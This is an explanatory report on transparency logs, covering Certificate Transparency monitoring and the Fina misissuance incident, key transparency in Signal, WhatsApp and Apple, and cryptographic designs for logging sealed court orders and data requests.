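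The certificates were in public logs, but nobody seems to have objected publicly until 1 September 2025, when someone posted about them on the forum Hacker News. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two reports through its vulnerability programme and mishandled both. Its staff noticed the problem on 3 September, from a mailing list. The same day, Youfu Zhang pointed out in *Incident Report* (2025) that three of the certificates were still valid, the oldest of them since May. Fina had already revoked the other nine, five of them within about half an hour of issue, apparently without telling Cloudflare.

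Cloudflare, which runs certificate logs and a monitor that warns customers about unauthorised certificates, wrote that it "failed three times." Its monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Even if it had, staff couldn't have reviewed every alert by hand because Cloudflare has so many genuine certificates, and it hadn't built good enough filters. Cloudflare also hadn't turned on the alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy.

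It was also lucky that the certificates were in the logs at all. Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android didn't trust Fina by default, although Microsoft did, and most DNS clients don't require SCTs. The certificates would have worked just as well if Fina hadn't logged them. Fina's explanation reads as if publishing them had been part of the mistake, and Cloudflare pointed out that it wasn't.

The signatures on the certificates showed that Fina had issued them, but not who had held the matching private keys. Fina said that the keys had never left its systems and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare had no way to check.

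Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning. Chrome and Mozilla did not trust Fina's certificates, so they had no trust to withdraw. They had decided to reject certificates issued after November 2024 by another authority, Entrust, because of concerns about its compliance with security standards. According to Cloudflare, Entrust arranged to keep providing certificates through a different authority, SSL.com.

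### How much monitors miss

Most website owners rely on someone else's monitor. In *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019), Li, Lin and colleagues calculated that running one in 2018 meant downloading at least 28 gigabytes a day. They searched five public monitors for every valid certificate belonging to the 1,000 most popular websites. Since nobody has a complete list, they combined the five sets of results and counted what each monitor had missed. The best, Censys, missed 12.6% and the worst, Google's, missed 52.3%. For a sample of sites ranked between 500,000 and a million, which have about eight certificates each instead of hundreds, the monitors missed only 0.2% to 6.7%.

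The high figures are probably too high. Ayer's company, SSLMate, supposedly missed 47.1%. In the discussion under Kimura (2023), *Reliability of Monitors*, Ayer replied that the researchers had read only the first page of SSLMate's longer answers and had counted certificates from authorities that no browser trusts. According to Ayer, they couldn't name one valid certificate that SSLMate had missed. Ayer has a product to defend, but the method is vulnerable to this kind of error. If one monitor returns an irrelevant certificate, it goes into the combined list and counts as a miss for the other four.

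A smaller test by Li and colleagues is more convincing because they obtained 102 certificates for their own domains and so knew what the monitors should find. Four monitors, including SSLMate's, returned all of them within eight hours. Facebook's monitor was still missing 21 about four weeks after the first batch.

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, followed six monitors for 52 days in early 2020 and separated certificates that a monitor missed on some days from those it never returned. The percentages are shares of 964,050 certificates for about 4,000 domains.

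| Monitor | Missed at some point | Never returned |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

About four-fifths of SSLMate's misses came with an error message, so a user would have known that the results were incomplete. Entrust's monitor returned no more than 5,000 results per search, which accounted for three-quarters of its misses. Delay was also a common cause of misses. Almost all late certificates appeared within two days at SSLMate and within six at crt.sh, but some took 51 days at Entrust, and an attacker could do a lot of harm even in six days.

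An attacker might also design a certificate to evade a particular monitor. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so a search for "www.facebook.com" would not have found a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", although browsers treat the two names as the same. *Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested five monitors and found that all now ignore case. Some still have trouble with certificates that contain unusual characters.

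Sun and colleagues proposed "watchers", which would keep comparing the monitors' answers and report any differences. That would expose a monitor that is worse than the rest, but not a certificate that every monitor misses.

### Knowing what should exist

Even a perfect monitor only gives a domain's owner a list of certificates. To pick out a false one, the owner must know independently which certificates should be on the list. Google knew in 2015 that it had not asked Thawte for a certificate. Cloudflare could have worked out that it had never dealt with Fina, but it had no quick way to compare the certificates it had requested with those in the logs.

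Dahlberg (2025), in *silentct*, describes a monitor that makes this comparison automatically:

1. Each server that obtains a certificate publishes it on a list of expected certificates, with a code that only someone who knows a shared secret could have produced.
2. The monitor reads the logs and picks out every certificate for the owner's domains.
3. It fetches the servers' lists, checks the codes and alerts the owner only about certificates that are on none of them.

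Dahlberg says the main problem so far has been that logs limit how fast a monitor can download. The method also depends on the servers being trustworthy. An intruder who takes one over could add a false certificate to its list, and the monitor would not raise an alert.

The list of what should exist can't come from the party being checked. Fina's own records would presumably have shown twelve tests, all accounted for. Readers of a factory regulator's log would likewise need an outside source, such as a list of licensed factories and their inspection due dates. Without one, they could read every entry and still not know that an inspection was missing or that an exemption was based on false information.

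### Blaming the right party

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, published by Timo Treitz and Robert Künnemann in September 2026, formally analyses who can be held responsible when a browser accepts a false certificate. Treitz and Künnemann wrote rules for how authorities, logs, monitors and browsers behave and gave them to Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols. The modelled attacker controls the network and can corrupt participants but can't break the cryptography. Tamarin tries to prove that a property holds in every possible sequence of events, with any number of participants, or to find an attack that violates it. The checks took about five hours of computing, and six of the proofs needed some human help.

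The property they wanted was that a browser accepts a certificate only if the domain's owner has confirmed its contents. A corrupt authority can always violate that. They therefore asked whether the evidence left behind identifies the culprits. They wrote tests that assign blame, for example to an authority whose signature is on a certificate that the monitor knows to be false. For the blame to be correct, the tests must meet several conditions, of which these are the main ones:

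- The tests blame someone if a browser has accepted a false certificate, and nobody if it hasn't.
- Everyone they blame really is corrupt.
- The parties they blame could have carried out the attack without other corrupt parties.
- No smaller group among those parties would have been enough.

The tests must identify two parties as jointly to blame if they needed each other's help, and as separately to blame if they acted independently, as when two authorities each issue a false certificate. Identifying only one culprit is not enough, though an earlier definition allowed it.

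Even a signature can leave some doubt about whom to blame, because authorities often delegate signing to subordinate authorities. Browser makers require each top-level authority to list its subordinates in a public database. If a listed subordinate signs a false certificate, then under the tests the subordinate is to blame. If the subordinate isn't listed, the blame falls on the top-level authority that secretly gave it the power to sign. Attribution therefore depends on the database being kept honestly, as well as on the log.

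### Who has to be honest

Treitz and Künnemann found that the answer differs sharply between designs:

| Design | Who must be honest for correct blame of an authority | Can an honest monitor identify a dishonest log? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency alone | Monitor and logs | No |
| With gossip | Monitor and logs | Yes |
| With SCT auditing | Monitor | Yes |
| With SCT auditing and receipts | Neither | Yes |

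Suppose again that Ana's browser accepts a false certificate for her bank. Under Certificate Transparency alone, if the log operators are honest, the monitor sees the certificate, and its signature identifies the authority that issued it. If the operators hide the certificate, the monitor has nothing to report. Ana has been deceived and the tests don't identify anyone to blame, so the first condition fails.

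With SCT auditing, Ana's browser sends the certificate directly to the monitor, so leaving it out of the logs no longer hides it. The monitor can blame the authority for the false certificate and the logs for omitting it. This works only for the few certificates that Chrome samples, and only if the monitor knows which certificates the bank requested. We can reasonably assume that a monitor run by the bank knows this, but only Google audits Chrome's samples, and it would need to know the same for millions of domains.

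With gossip, Ana's browser sends the monitor only a tree head. The tree head can expose a split view but doesn't contain the certificate or the authority's signature. Analysis with Tamarin showed that a dishonest log could hide a genuine certificate and make it look as if the authority had done something wrong. The monitor would correctly blame the log but couldn't tell whether the authority had cheated too.

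Who can be blamed therefore depends on what gets published. A full certificate can be used to prove misconduct by the authority that issued it, but the SCTs and tree heads exchanged through gossip can only be used to prove misconduct by a log. If a log published only hashes of certificates, nobody could use them to prove an authority's misconduct until someone produced the certificates.

A dishonest monitor might ignore the false certificate, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had ever received it. Treitz and Künnemann therefore tried having the monitor sign a receipt for each certificate it is sent. Ana's browser can refuse to continue without one. If the bank later discovers the false certificate and obtains the receipt, it can prove that the monitor saw the certificate and failed to report it. With receipts, the tests assign blame correctly even if the authority, the logs and the monitor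 are all corrupt.

Getting the receipt to the bank is difficult because Ana's browser would have to find the bank's real server, and the false certificate is meant to prevent that. The bank could instead pose as a customer from time to time and see whether the monitor reacts. Treitz and Künnemann present receipts to show that monitors can be held to account, but they haven't worked out a practical system.

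Most connections today have neither auditing nor receipts, so their users still depend on the log operators' honesty. Chrome and Firefox trust logs from seven operators, and Safari from eight. A certificate needs SCTs from at least two operators, and the attacker chooses which two, so two operators willing to cheat are enough. If there are N operators and a certificate needs SCTs from n of them, at least N − (n − 1) must be honest to prevent this. That is six of the seven for Chrome and Firefox, and seven of the eight for Safari.

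This is much more demanding than the quorum rule for witnesses, which can tolerate three dishonest ones out of ten. It also means that cheaper logs may not make collusion harder, as hoped, by attracting more operators. With 20 operators and still only two SCTs required, 19 would have to be honest, because each new operator is another possible accomplice. Requiring SCTs from four of today's seven operators would reduce the number that must be honest to four, but certificates would be larger, and authorities would have to wait for more logs to respond.

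Switching browsers doesn't help much, because their lists of log operators are almost the same. A website sends its certificate before it can detect the visitor's browser, so it needs SCTs that Chrome will accept, and its owner has little reason to add others. Google therefore largely decides which operators everyone has to trust, and is one of them itself.

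## Key transparency: a checked log whose entries stay private

Monitors can find a false certificate because every certificate in a log is public. A messaging company can't publish its directory of users, because that would reveal who uses the app. Key transparency lets outsiders check such a directory without reading it.

### The wrong key

When Ben sends Ana a message on Signal or WhatsApp, his phone gets Ana's public key from the company's server and encrypts the message with it, so only her phone can read it. Anyone who controls the server can send Ben their own key instead, read the message, encrypt it again with Ana's real key and pass it on. The encryption works normally at every step, and neither Ana nor Ben notices anything.

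In *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, Signal's account of its new defence, Yen (2026) considers this attack very unlikely. It would take an outsider who can get past a major cloud provider's security, or an insider who targets a particular account. In *CONIKS*, Melara, Blankstein and colleagues (2015) also worried that governments might order a company to carry it out.

Users could already protect themselves by comparing a long code, which Signal calls a safety number, in person or over another channel. According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit*, almost nobody did.

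Certificate Transparency relies on monitors that read the whole log. Melara and colleagues thought that website owners might pay for monitoring, but they couldn't see who would do it for ordinary people for free. In CONIKS, the system that introduced key transparency, each user's phone checks only that user's entry. Melara and colleagues calculated that each phone would download less than 20 kilobytes a day to do this, even if the service had billions of users.

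### Looking up one name

The IETF is drafting a standard for key transparency. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) describes the overall design, and *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026) gives the details. The directory links each name, such as a phone number, to a public key. A user's first key is version 0, and each change creates a new version.

The company stores the entries in a prefix tree, a Merkle tree in which an entry's position depends on its name and version rather than on when it arrived. The company turns the name and version into a string of bits, which gives the route down from the top, left for 0 and right for 1. Real strings have 256 bits, but three are enough for an example with four users, each on version 0.

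```
                   top
              /           \
            0               1
          /   \           /   \
       001     011      10    (empty)
       Ana     Ben     /  \
                    100    101
                   Carla   Dan
```

When Ben looks Ana up, the company sends him her key with an inclusion proof, much as with an ordinary log. Unlike a certificate log, a prefix tree also allows a short proof that an entry is absent. Suppose version 1 of Ana's key would belong at 110. To show that it doesn't exist, the company sends h(10) and h(0), the hashes that cover all entries starting with 10 and with 0.

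1. Hash h(10) with a string of zeros, which stands for the empty branch. This gives h(1).
2. Hash h(0) with h(1), and compare the result with the tree's top hash.

If they match, no entry starts with 11, so Ana has no version 1.

Ben's phone also has to confirm that it has her latest key. It checks versions 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on until one is absent, then does a binary search between that version and the last one it found. If the latest is version 6, the company proves that 0, 1 and 3 exist, that 7 doesn't, and then that 5 and 6 do. The company can't pass off version 5 as the latest, because it would have to prove that version 6 is absent.

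The bit strings can't be ordinary hashes, because phone numbers are too easy to guess. The company therefore uses a verifiable random function (VRF), which only the holder of a secret key can compute. The output looks random, but the company can prove to Ben that a given string is the right one for Ana's number. Each name and version has exactly one valid string, so the company can't store two keys for Ana in different places and show her one and Ben the other, with valid proofs for both.

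The tree stores only commitments to the keys, and the company opens a commitment for people who are allowed to look up that key. The company can also add fake entries to hide how many users it has and how often they change keys.

Nobody can efficiently prove that a new version of a prefix tree still contains everything in the old one. So whenever the tree changes, the company adds the new top hash and the time to an ordinary append-only log. It signs this log's tree head, and a consistency proof shows that the company hasn't replaced any earlier state of the directory.

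A phone can search this directory for someone's key, update its owner's key, or monitor entries in the background. Updates go into the tree before the company confirms them, so there is no equivalent of an SCT, a promise that a certificate log might fail to keep. Monitoring checks that the owner's entry hasn't changed unexpectedly and that the log still contains what the phone previously received from it.

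All this protects only the names in the log. Suppose Ben searches for Ana's username, and the company converts it to an internal account number before consulting the log. The company could then substitute the number of an account it controls. McMillion considers that equivalent to having no key transparency.

### From a false key to a warning

Suppose Ana has been using version 0 of her key since January, and an intruder takes over the server on a Monday.

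1. The intruder adds version 1 of Ana's entry, with a key of their own. The outside auditor sees a correctly made change and signs the new tree head.
2. On Tuesday Ben's phone looks Ana up and receives version 1 with valid proofs. The intruder reads Ben's messages and forwards them.
3. On Wednesday Ana's phone makes its regular check. It has no record of a version after 0, so it needs proof that version 1 is absent. The server can't provide one that matches the signed tree head, and the phone warns her.
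4. Ana has the false key removed and tells Ben, over another channel, that someone may have read his messages.

The intruder could try to delete version 1 before Wednesday, but under the IETF draft, an auditor refuses to approve a deletion until the entry has been in at least one of the directory states that owners are expected to check. These occur about once per monitoring period. Adding Ana's real key back as version 2 doesn't work either, because her phone would find two versions it never requested.

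Signal adapted its system from an earlier draft. In Yen's description, Ben has to help catch an intruder who restores the real key. He should look Ana up again later and, if her key has changed, ask her whether she changed it. But Signal checks a contact's key only when the user starts the check, so Ana's own phone probably does most of the checking.

Even when Ana knows the key is false, she may be unable to prove it. People lose their phones and need new keys, so the company could claim she had asked for one. Melara and colleagues offered a stricter setting, under which other users' phones accept a new key only if the old one has signed it. This would block the intruder's key, but if Ana lost her old key, she could never regain control of her username.

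Discovering an attack also depends on Ana's phone coming online regularly and keeping its records. McMillion and Linker warn that users may miss an attack if they stay offline longer than the log keeps its old states. A program that keeps no records gets almost no more protection than it would from checking the company's signature.

### Making sure everyone sees the same directory

The intruder's best option is a split view, in which Ana sees a directory without version 1 and Ben sees one with it. McMillion describes three ways to detect this. In the simplest, a trusted third party checks that the log only grows and signs its tree heads, as a witness does.

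A phone can also request a tree head over an anonymous channel and compare it with the one it receives when it identifies itself. To keep deceiving Ana, the server would have to recognise her anonymous request and send the same tree head it shows her otherwise. If it guessed correctly half the time, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten checks.

Finally, users can compare tree heads directly, for example by scanning a code on each other's phones. As with gossip about certificates, this works only if the comparisons link all users into one network.

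Companies can choose between three arrangements, which the draft calls deployment modes:

| Mode | Who stores the log | Who checks it | What the outside party learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact monitoring | The company | Users, who recheck recently added keys and compare tree heads | There is no outside party |
| Third-party auditing | Mainly the company | An auditor, who checks each change and signs tree heads | The number, order and rough timing of changes |
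| Third-party management | Mainly the outside party | The company and the manager check each other | Nearly everything the company knows |

Contact monitoring requires the most from users, and third-party management gives another organisation the names. Auditing avoids both problems, but users have to trust the auditor not to collude with the company. Auditors normally work in the background to avoid slowing the log down, so their signatures lag behind it and the company has to set a maximum delay.

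A company can use several auditors and require at least a majority of them to sign. Under the quorum rule for witnesses, two signatures out of three are enough only if all three auditors are honest.

### Signal's three auditors

Signal launched automatic key verification on 11 August 2026. The app regularly checks the user's own phone number and username in the log. To check someone else, the user opens the safety number screen and taps "Verify automatically". A green tick appears if the check succeeds.

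Signal's app requires signatures from three auditors, according to Trail of Bits, the security firm that runs one of them. Cloudflare runs another, and Signal runs the third. A permanent split view would need all three to cooperate. Signal's own auditor offers little protection against Signal or an intruder who has taken over its systems, so the independent check comes from the other two. The Next Web counted only those two and wasn't sure they were enough.

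Trail of Bits isn't paid for the auditing. It wrote its auditing program from scratch, following the specification, so a bug in Signal's code is less likely to affect the audit too.

The app accepts a tree head only if all three auditors have endorsed that version of the log within the past seven days. A dishonest server could therefore maintain a split view, and let someone read Ana's messages, for up to a week before users began to see warnings. A shorter limit would expose the server sooner but leave auditors less time to recover from a fault. Because Signal requires all three signatures, any one auditor can cause warnings for everybody by going offline for more than a week.

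The auditors never see phone numbers, usernames or public keys in readable form. They can tell that an entry changed and roughly when, but under the IETF design they can't tell whether the entry belongs to a new user, an existing one or nobody.

Signal acknowledges the feature's limits. A user needs the contact's current phone number, so it often doesn't work for people who met through usernames, and it stops working when a contact changes number. It also doesn't show who is using an account. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* warns that someone can still pretend to be another person and that the feature doesn't prevent account takeovers. This gap matters because, according to The Next Web, Russian hackers have targeted Signal accounts through linked devices and recovery keys instead of attacking the encryption.

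The warning is vague. According to Trail of Bits, if the app can't verify the log or finds an unexpected key, it shows a message that the feature is "currently unavailable for your device". A check can also be unavailable because the phone's clock is wrong, and Signal tells users that a missing or changing status doesn't indicate a compromised chat. That is usually true, but it could lead a victim to ignore the only sign of an attack.

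### WhatsApp and Apple

WhatsApp and Apple both launched key logs in 2023, according to *Auditing Key Transparency*, a talk by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, engineers from Cloudflare and WhatsApp. Cloudflare has audited WhatsApp's log since September 2024. Meunier and Galicer explain in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* that Cloudflare checks that WhatsApp has published only one version of each directory state, and that each state follows correctly from the last. WhatsApp publishes the proofs, so anyone can repeat the second check.

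WhatsApp is meant to publish a new state every 30 seconds. During one incident it couldn't, and the backlog of updates made the proofs six times larger, more than Cloudflare had planned for. Cloudflare resumed signing once the problem was fixed. Galicer and colleagues say there are still few auditors because the field is new, companies use different designs, and large directories take a lot of resources to check. As a result, Cloudflare now audits both WhatsApp and Signal.

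Apple's version for iMessage, Contact Key Verification, is optional. 9to5Mac reported that it alerts users if Apple's servers return device keys that the system hasn't verified, and that nobody had yet seen this kind of attack in practice. The lack of known attacks makes it hard to judge how well such systems would work against a real attacker.

### Confidential registers in general

The same method could work for other confidential registers, as long as each affected party watches its own entries and outsiders check the structure. Suppose the factory regulator must keep its inspection results confidential. Each factory could look up its own results, while a university checks every change to the tree without learning which factory it concerns. If the regulator later changed a pass to a fail, the factory would see a new version of its entry. To hide the change, the regulator would have to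 show the factory a different tree from the one it shows others, and an honest auditor would refuse to sign both.

The operator of such a register can also delete personal data from it. McMillion points out that the company can erase a key and the random value that opens its commitment, after which the commitment left in the log reveals nothing. The VRF output takes longer to remove because older states of the directory still contain it. A regulator could misuse deletion to destroy an embarrassing record, which is another reason to deposit copies with an independent body.

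Someone who knows the facts still has to check each entry and have a reason to object. Ana will object to a false key because it harms her. A factory with an improper exemption would not object to its entry, because it benefits from the exemption, and the neighbours who breathe its smoke would have no entry of their own to check.

People also can't watch an entry if they don't know it exists. Someone who has never installed Signal has no app checking her phone number, so she wouldn't notice if an intruder registered a key for it. She could be reassured by a proof that the log has no entry for her, but only if she thought to ask, knew which name to search for and got an answer. The police would not tell a suspect whether there was a warrant to read his email, so somebody else, such as a judge, would have to watch that entry for him.

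## Secret court orders and data requests: earlier designs for accountable secrecy

In the United States, police often need a judge's order to make an email company hand over a suspect's emails. The judge usually seals the order, which hides it from the public, and may add a gag order that forbids the company to tell its customer. Some secrecy is necessary because a suspect who learned of the order could destroy evidence. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Frankle, Park and colleagues designed a public log for these orders. Their design is the closest precedent for logging official decisions that must stay confidential for a time.

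### Orders that nobody counted

The idea came from complaints by Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Houston who ruled on surveillance requests. Smith (2012) reported in *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered* that the city's magistrate judges sealed 3,886 surveillance orders "until further order of the court" between 1995 and 2007. In 2008, all but about eight of them (99.8%) were still sealed. The investigations had ended long before, but judges almost never had a reason to reopen the files.

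Hardly anyone appeals these orders. The suspect has the strongest motive to appeal but doesn't know the order exists. Companies save money by complying. The government could appeal when a judge denies its request, but it often prefers not to risk a precedent that would make surveillance harder. According to Smith, no appeals court considered what the police had to show to get a phone-tracking order until 2010, when magistrate judges were already issuing tens of thousands of them a year.

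Nobody knew how many surveillance orders there were, either. The courts' research agency had counted the sealed cases filed in 2006, but it left out every case with any public information. Smith's staff checked court records in three districts and found that judges had issued sealed orders in 40% to 47% of magistrate cases. Smith applied the lowest rate to the whole country, made a similar estimate for another class of case, and assumed that 60% of the orders concerned electronic surveillance, as in Houston. The result was just over 30,000 orders in one year, more than thirty times the yearly caseload of the better-known secret court for foreign intelligence. Three districts are a small sample for a national estimate, and Smith called the figure tentative.

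A 2008 ruling, *In Re Sealing & Non-Disclosure of Pen/Trap/2703(D) Orders*, describes how Houston's court numbered its sealed cases. Staff entered them by hand in a cloth-bound volume called the Green Book. They later copied the entries to the public electronic docket, showing only a number and a type, such as "H-08-218M Pen Register" (a pen register records the numbers that a phone dials). Outsiders can check a list like that for missing numbers. But nationally, 39% of the completely sealed magistrate cases were not in the electronic system.

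Smith proposed a public cover sheet for every order, giving the kind of data, the suspected crime, the length of the seal and the reasons for it. Anyone could count the sheets and ask to see an order once its seal had expired. Frankle and colleagues saw limits to this approach, because a careful criminal might learn something from the details and because the sheet can't show whether the police followed the order.

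### One order, from judge to company

Suppose detectives want a month of emails from dan@example.com. In the 2018 design, the judge, the detectives and the company all post signed entries to one log, which the courts' administrative office or a group of appeals courts could run:

1. The judge approves the request and signs an order. She posts a commitment to the order, along with the date on which the seal expires. She can add as much of the cover sheet as the court thinks safe.
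2. The detectives send the company the order and their request. They post a commitment to the request, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches an order in the log.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and checks the request against the detectives' commitment. It hands over the emails, then posts a commitment to its reply and a proof that it supplied only what the order covers.
4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open the judge's commitment. If the court releases an altered order, it won't match. If the court refuses, the public can see which order is overdue.

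Frankle and colleagues assume that everyone sees the same log, so a real log would also need witnesses or some other protection against split views.

This design assumes that judges will follow the rules but may forget when seals expire, and that police and companies may cheat. For example, a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 allegedly forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under this design, a forger would need a judge's signing key, because without one the log would contain no judge's commitment matching the false request.

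### Hiding a document that people can guess

Court orders follow standard forms, so a plain hash would not hide them. Suppose the form contains only an email address, a date and a judge's name. Dan could fill it in with his own address, every date in the past year and each of the roughly 900 federal judges. A laptop can hash all 365 × 900 = 328,500 versions in about a second. If one of the hashes is in the log, he knows that the police want his emails.

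The random string in the judge's commitment prevents this. It is 256 bits long, so Dan would have to try about 10⁷⁷ strings for each version of the form. The detectives and the company receive the string with the order, so they can still check the commitment. The judge has to choose a new string for each order. If she reused one, opening one old order would reveal the string for all the others, and Dan could start guessing again.

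Frankle and colleagues used this method in their tests. For matters such as national security, they suggest commitments that hide their contents from any computer, however powerful. The best known is the Pedersen commitment. In a toy version, the judge commits to account number m with a random number r by calculating 2ᵐ × 3ʳ, dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. For account 4 and random number 2, that is 16 × 9 = 144, which leaves 6. But account 5 with random number 6 also leaves 6, and so does every other account number from 0 to 10 with the right random number. Dan therefore learns nothing about the account number from the 6 in the log.

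The drawback is that a judge who could find those other combinations could open the commitment to show a different account. Finding them is easy with numbers this small. Nobody can do it with the very large numbers real systems use, although a powerful enough quantum computer could. Neither kind of commitment stops a judge from logging several versions of an order and opening the convenient one, so the log would still need to be limited to one commitment per numbered case.

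### Proving a match without showing the documents

Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) use the term "verification dilemmas" for situations in which people can prove a fact only by risking the exposure of sensitive information. The detectives face one because the obvious way to show that their request matches the order is to publish both. A zero-knowledge proof lets them show the match without revealing either document. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent such proofs in the 1980s, worked on both the 2022 article and the 2018 design.

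The toy numbers show how a proof can reveal that two commitments match without revealing anything else about the account. The judge's commitment to account 4 is 6. The detectives commit to the same account with random number 4, which gives 16 × 81 = 1,296, and dividing by 23 leaves a remainder of 8. The judge has written her random number, 2, in the sealed order, so the detectives can subtract it from theirs and publish the difference, which is also 2. Anyone can then multiply the judge's 6 by 3² to get 54, which also leaves 8 when divided by 23. This matches the detectives' commitment, as it should when both contain the same account, but every account number still fits equally well. With realistically large numbers, detectives who had requested a different account could not find a difference that passes the check.

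Frankle and colleagues used a general-purpose type of proof called a SNARK, which works with ordinary hashes and, in principle, with any rule that a computer can check. They built three proofs:

- The person who posted a commitment is able to open it.
- Two commitments have the same content.
- A commitment has the same content as one of up to 1,000 others, without revealing which. This hides which judge approved the request and when.

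Each proof is 287 bytes and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to generate. Checking a match between two commitments took a few milliseconds, and checking one commitment against 1,000 took about a third of a second. Those times would hardly matter in a process that often takes hours or days.

But the tests covered only part of the design. The longest message was 1,232 bytes, which is enough for an email address or a short order but not for the contents of a mailbox. The team also did not build the proof that a company's reply stays within the order. SNARKs of this type also need keys made from random data that must then be destroyed, because anyone who kept the data could prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several courts and other public institutions make the keys together, which is safe as long as at least one of them is honest.

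A proof of this kind can show that two account numbers match, but not that the police had good grounds for suspicion or that the judge was right to approve the surveillance.

### Adding up numbers that nobody may see

In 2018, some of the few public figures on these requests came from companies. Google reported 27,850 requests from American law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts. Frankle and colleagues wanted the courts to use secure multiparty computation to publish their own totals without any judge having to reveal her caseload, even to other courts.

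Each judge splits her number into random-looking shares and sends one to each of the twelve regional appeals courts. The table shows a version with two judges and three appeals courts, in which everybody keeps only the last three digits of any sum.

| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, 7 orders | 412 | 893 | 702 | 007 |
| Judge B, 12 orders | 655 | 140 | 217 | 012 |
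| Each court's sum | 067 | 033 | 919 | 019 |

The courts publish only the bottom row, which adds up to the correct total of 19. Even if Courts 1 and 2 pooled everything they have, they could not work out Judge A's number, because the missing share could be anything. With twelve courts, the judges' numbers stay secret as long as one court keeps its shares to itself.

In a simpler arrangement, which relies on two institutions not to collude, adding up figures from 400 parties took just under 75 seconds. When all the judges took part in the computation as equals, adding up figures from 300 of them took nearly eight minutes. When the appeals courts did the computation instead, adding up figures from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. Questions such as "How many judges sent Google more than ten orders?" are much harder to compute, and took tens of minutes in the larger tests.

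These times come from a simulation that ran all the participants on one 16-core computer with random data, and the 20 seconds don't include sending the shares to the appeals courts. But even a system a hundred times slower would be fast enough for a report that comes out twice a year. Accuracy is a bigger concern, because the method adds up whatever the judges enter, and Frankle and colleagues trust them to enter the right numbers.

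### When police and company cooperate

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force a log to match what happened, so they rely on the participants to watch each other. If detectives log one request and send the company another, the company can see the difference and tell the judge. If the company logs a false reply, the detectives can report it. Each has a reason to report the other, because staying silent could make it look complicit.

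Frankle and colleagues also admit that this fails if the detectives and the company work together. The two can post nothing, or post false entries that agree with one another, as an inspector and an AI developer could. In that case, the researchers rely on the trial judge, who should check that the right entries are in the log when prosecutors present the data as evidence.

The trial judge would then be a relying party, like a browser that rejects an unlogged certificate. But this protects only people whose cases reach trial. Smith's main worry was about people whom the police never charge, such as the target of someone who spies on a love interest and doesn't intend to use the results in court.

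Companies sometimes hand over data informally. *SAMPL* (Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding by the US Justice Department's inspector general that phone company employees had given the FBI records in response to spoken and emailed requests, without any legal process. A log would not have recorded these disclosures. The employees believed the requests concerned major counterterrorism investigations, and they probably didn't think of themselves as conspirators.

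### When the law is secret too

The 2018 design assumes that the public knows the rules, even if it can't see the orders. Goldwasser and Park (2017) had already considered the case where the rules are secret too, as with some American national security law. In their scheme, an agency can prove that a hidden record complies with a hidden rule. The log prevents backdating and makes agencies accountable for deletions. A variant can charge an agency a fee for a violation without revealing the record.

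This could show that officials are following a secret rule, but the public can't judge a rule it hasn't seen. Every record would comply with a rule that permits everything, so someone with access to the text, such as a legislative committee, would still have to decide whether the rule is acceptable.

### Letting people check their own records

*Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) takes British practice as one of its starting points. British public authorities made about 750,000 requests a year for communications data, such as records of who called whom. No outside body reviewed a request when it was made, but an official auditor, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, later examined the records and published statistics.

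The VAMS system lets people look for data requests about themselves. Each log entry has a label calculated from the authority's identifier for the person, the phone company's identifier for the same person, and a counter. Someone who knows both identifiers can calculate the labels for counter values 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first one that isn't in the log. The labels look random to everyone else, and only the person concerned and the auditors can decrypt the entries. The identifiers must be hard to guess, or a stranger could run the same search.

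A suspect could do the same and would learn that the police had requested his records. The system therefore seems better suited to medical records, its other main example, than to a live investigation, unless the police can delay the log entry.

VAMS also lets people check the auditor's statistics. For statistics that combine several facts, the auditor publishes three scrambled copies of each record. For any yes-or-no fact, the true answer appears in two of the copies and the opposite in the third. If 30 out of 100 requests were urgent, the word "urgent" appears 60 times in the copies of those requests and 70 times in the copies of the others. Anyone can subtract the number of requests, 100, from the total of 130 to get 30. People can confirm that their own copies were published, but strangers can't easily tell which three belong together. Counts of combinations, such as urgent requests about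 stolen phones, are only estimates. In a test with a million records, the error was below 2% for combinations that occurred in about 11% of them.

Hicks and colleagues criticise the 2018 design for trying to build compliance with the law into a mathematical proof. British law requires requests to be "necessary and proportionate", and a computer can't reliably decide whether they are. Hicks and colleagues leave that judgment to human auditors and use the log to make sure that the auditors see genuine records. That seems right for most official decisions, where the difficult part is judgment. One version of VAMS runs on Trillian, software that generalises the logs used for certificates, and handled 102 requests a second, far more than the one every nine seconds or so that Britain needed.

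VAMS has the same gap as the 2018 design. Hicks and colleagues assume that the authority and the phone company don't collude, because together they "could then simply bypass the system".

### An enforcer in the middle

Panwar and colleagues doubted that police and companies would watch each other, because either might forget to post entries and a company might be afraid to report the police. They also objected that the 2018 proofs show only that someone knows what an order contains, not that anyone has obeyed it. This is a little unfair, since one of those proofs does show that the request names the same account as the order. But the objection holds for the emails in the company's reply, for which nobody built a proof.

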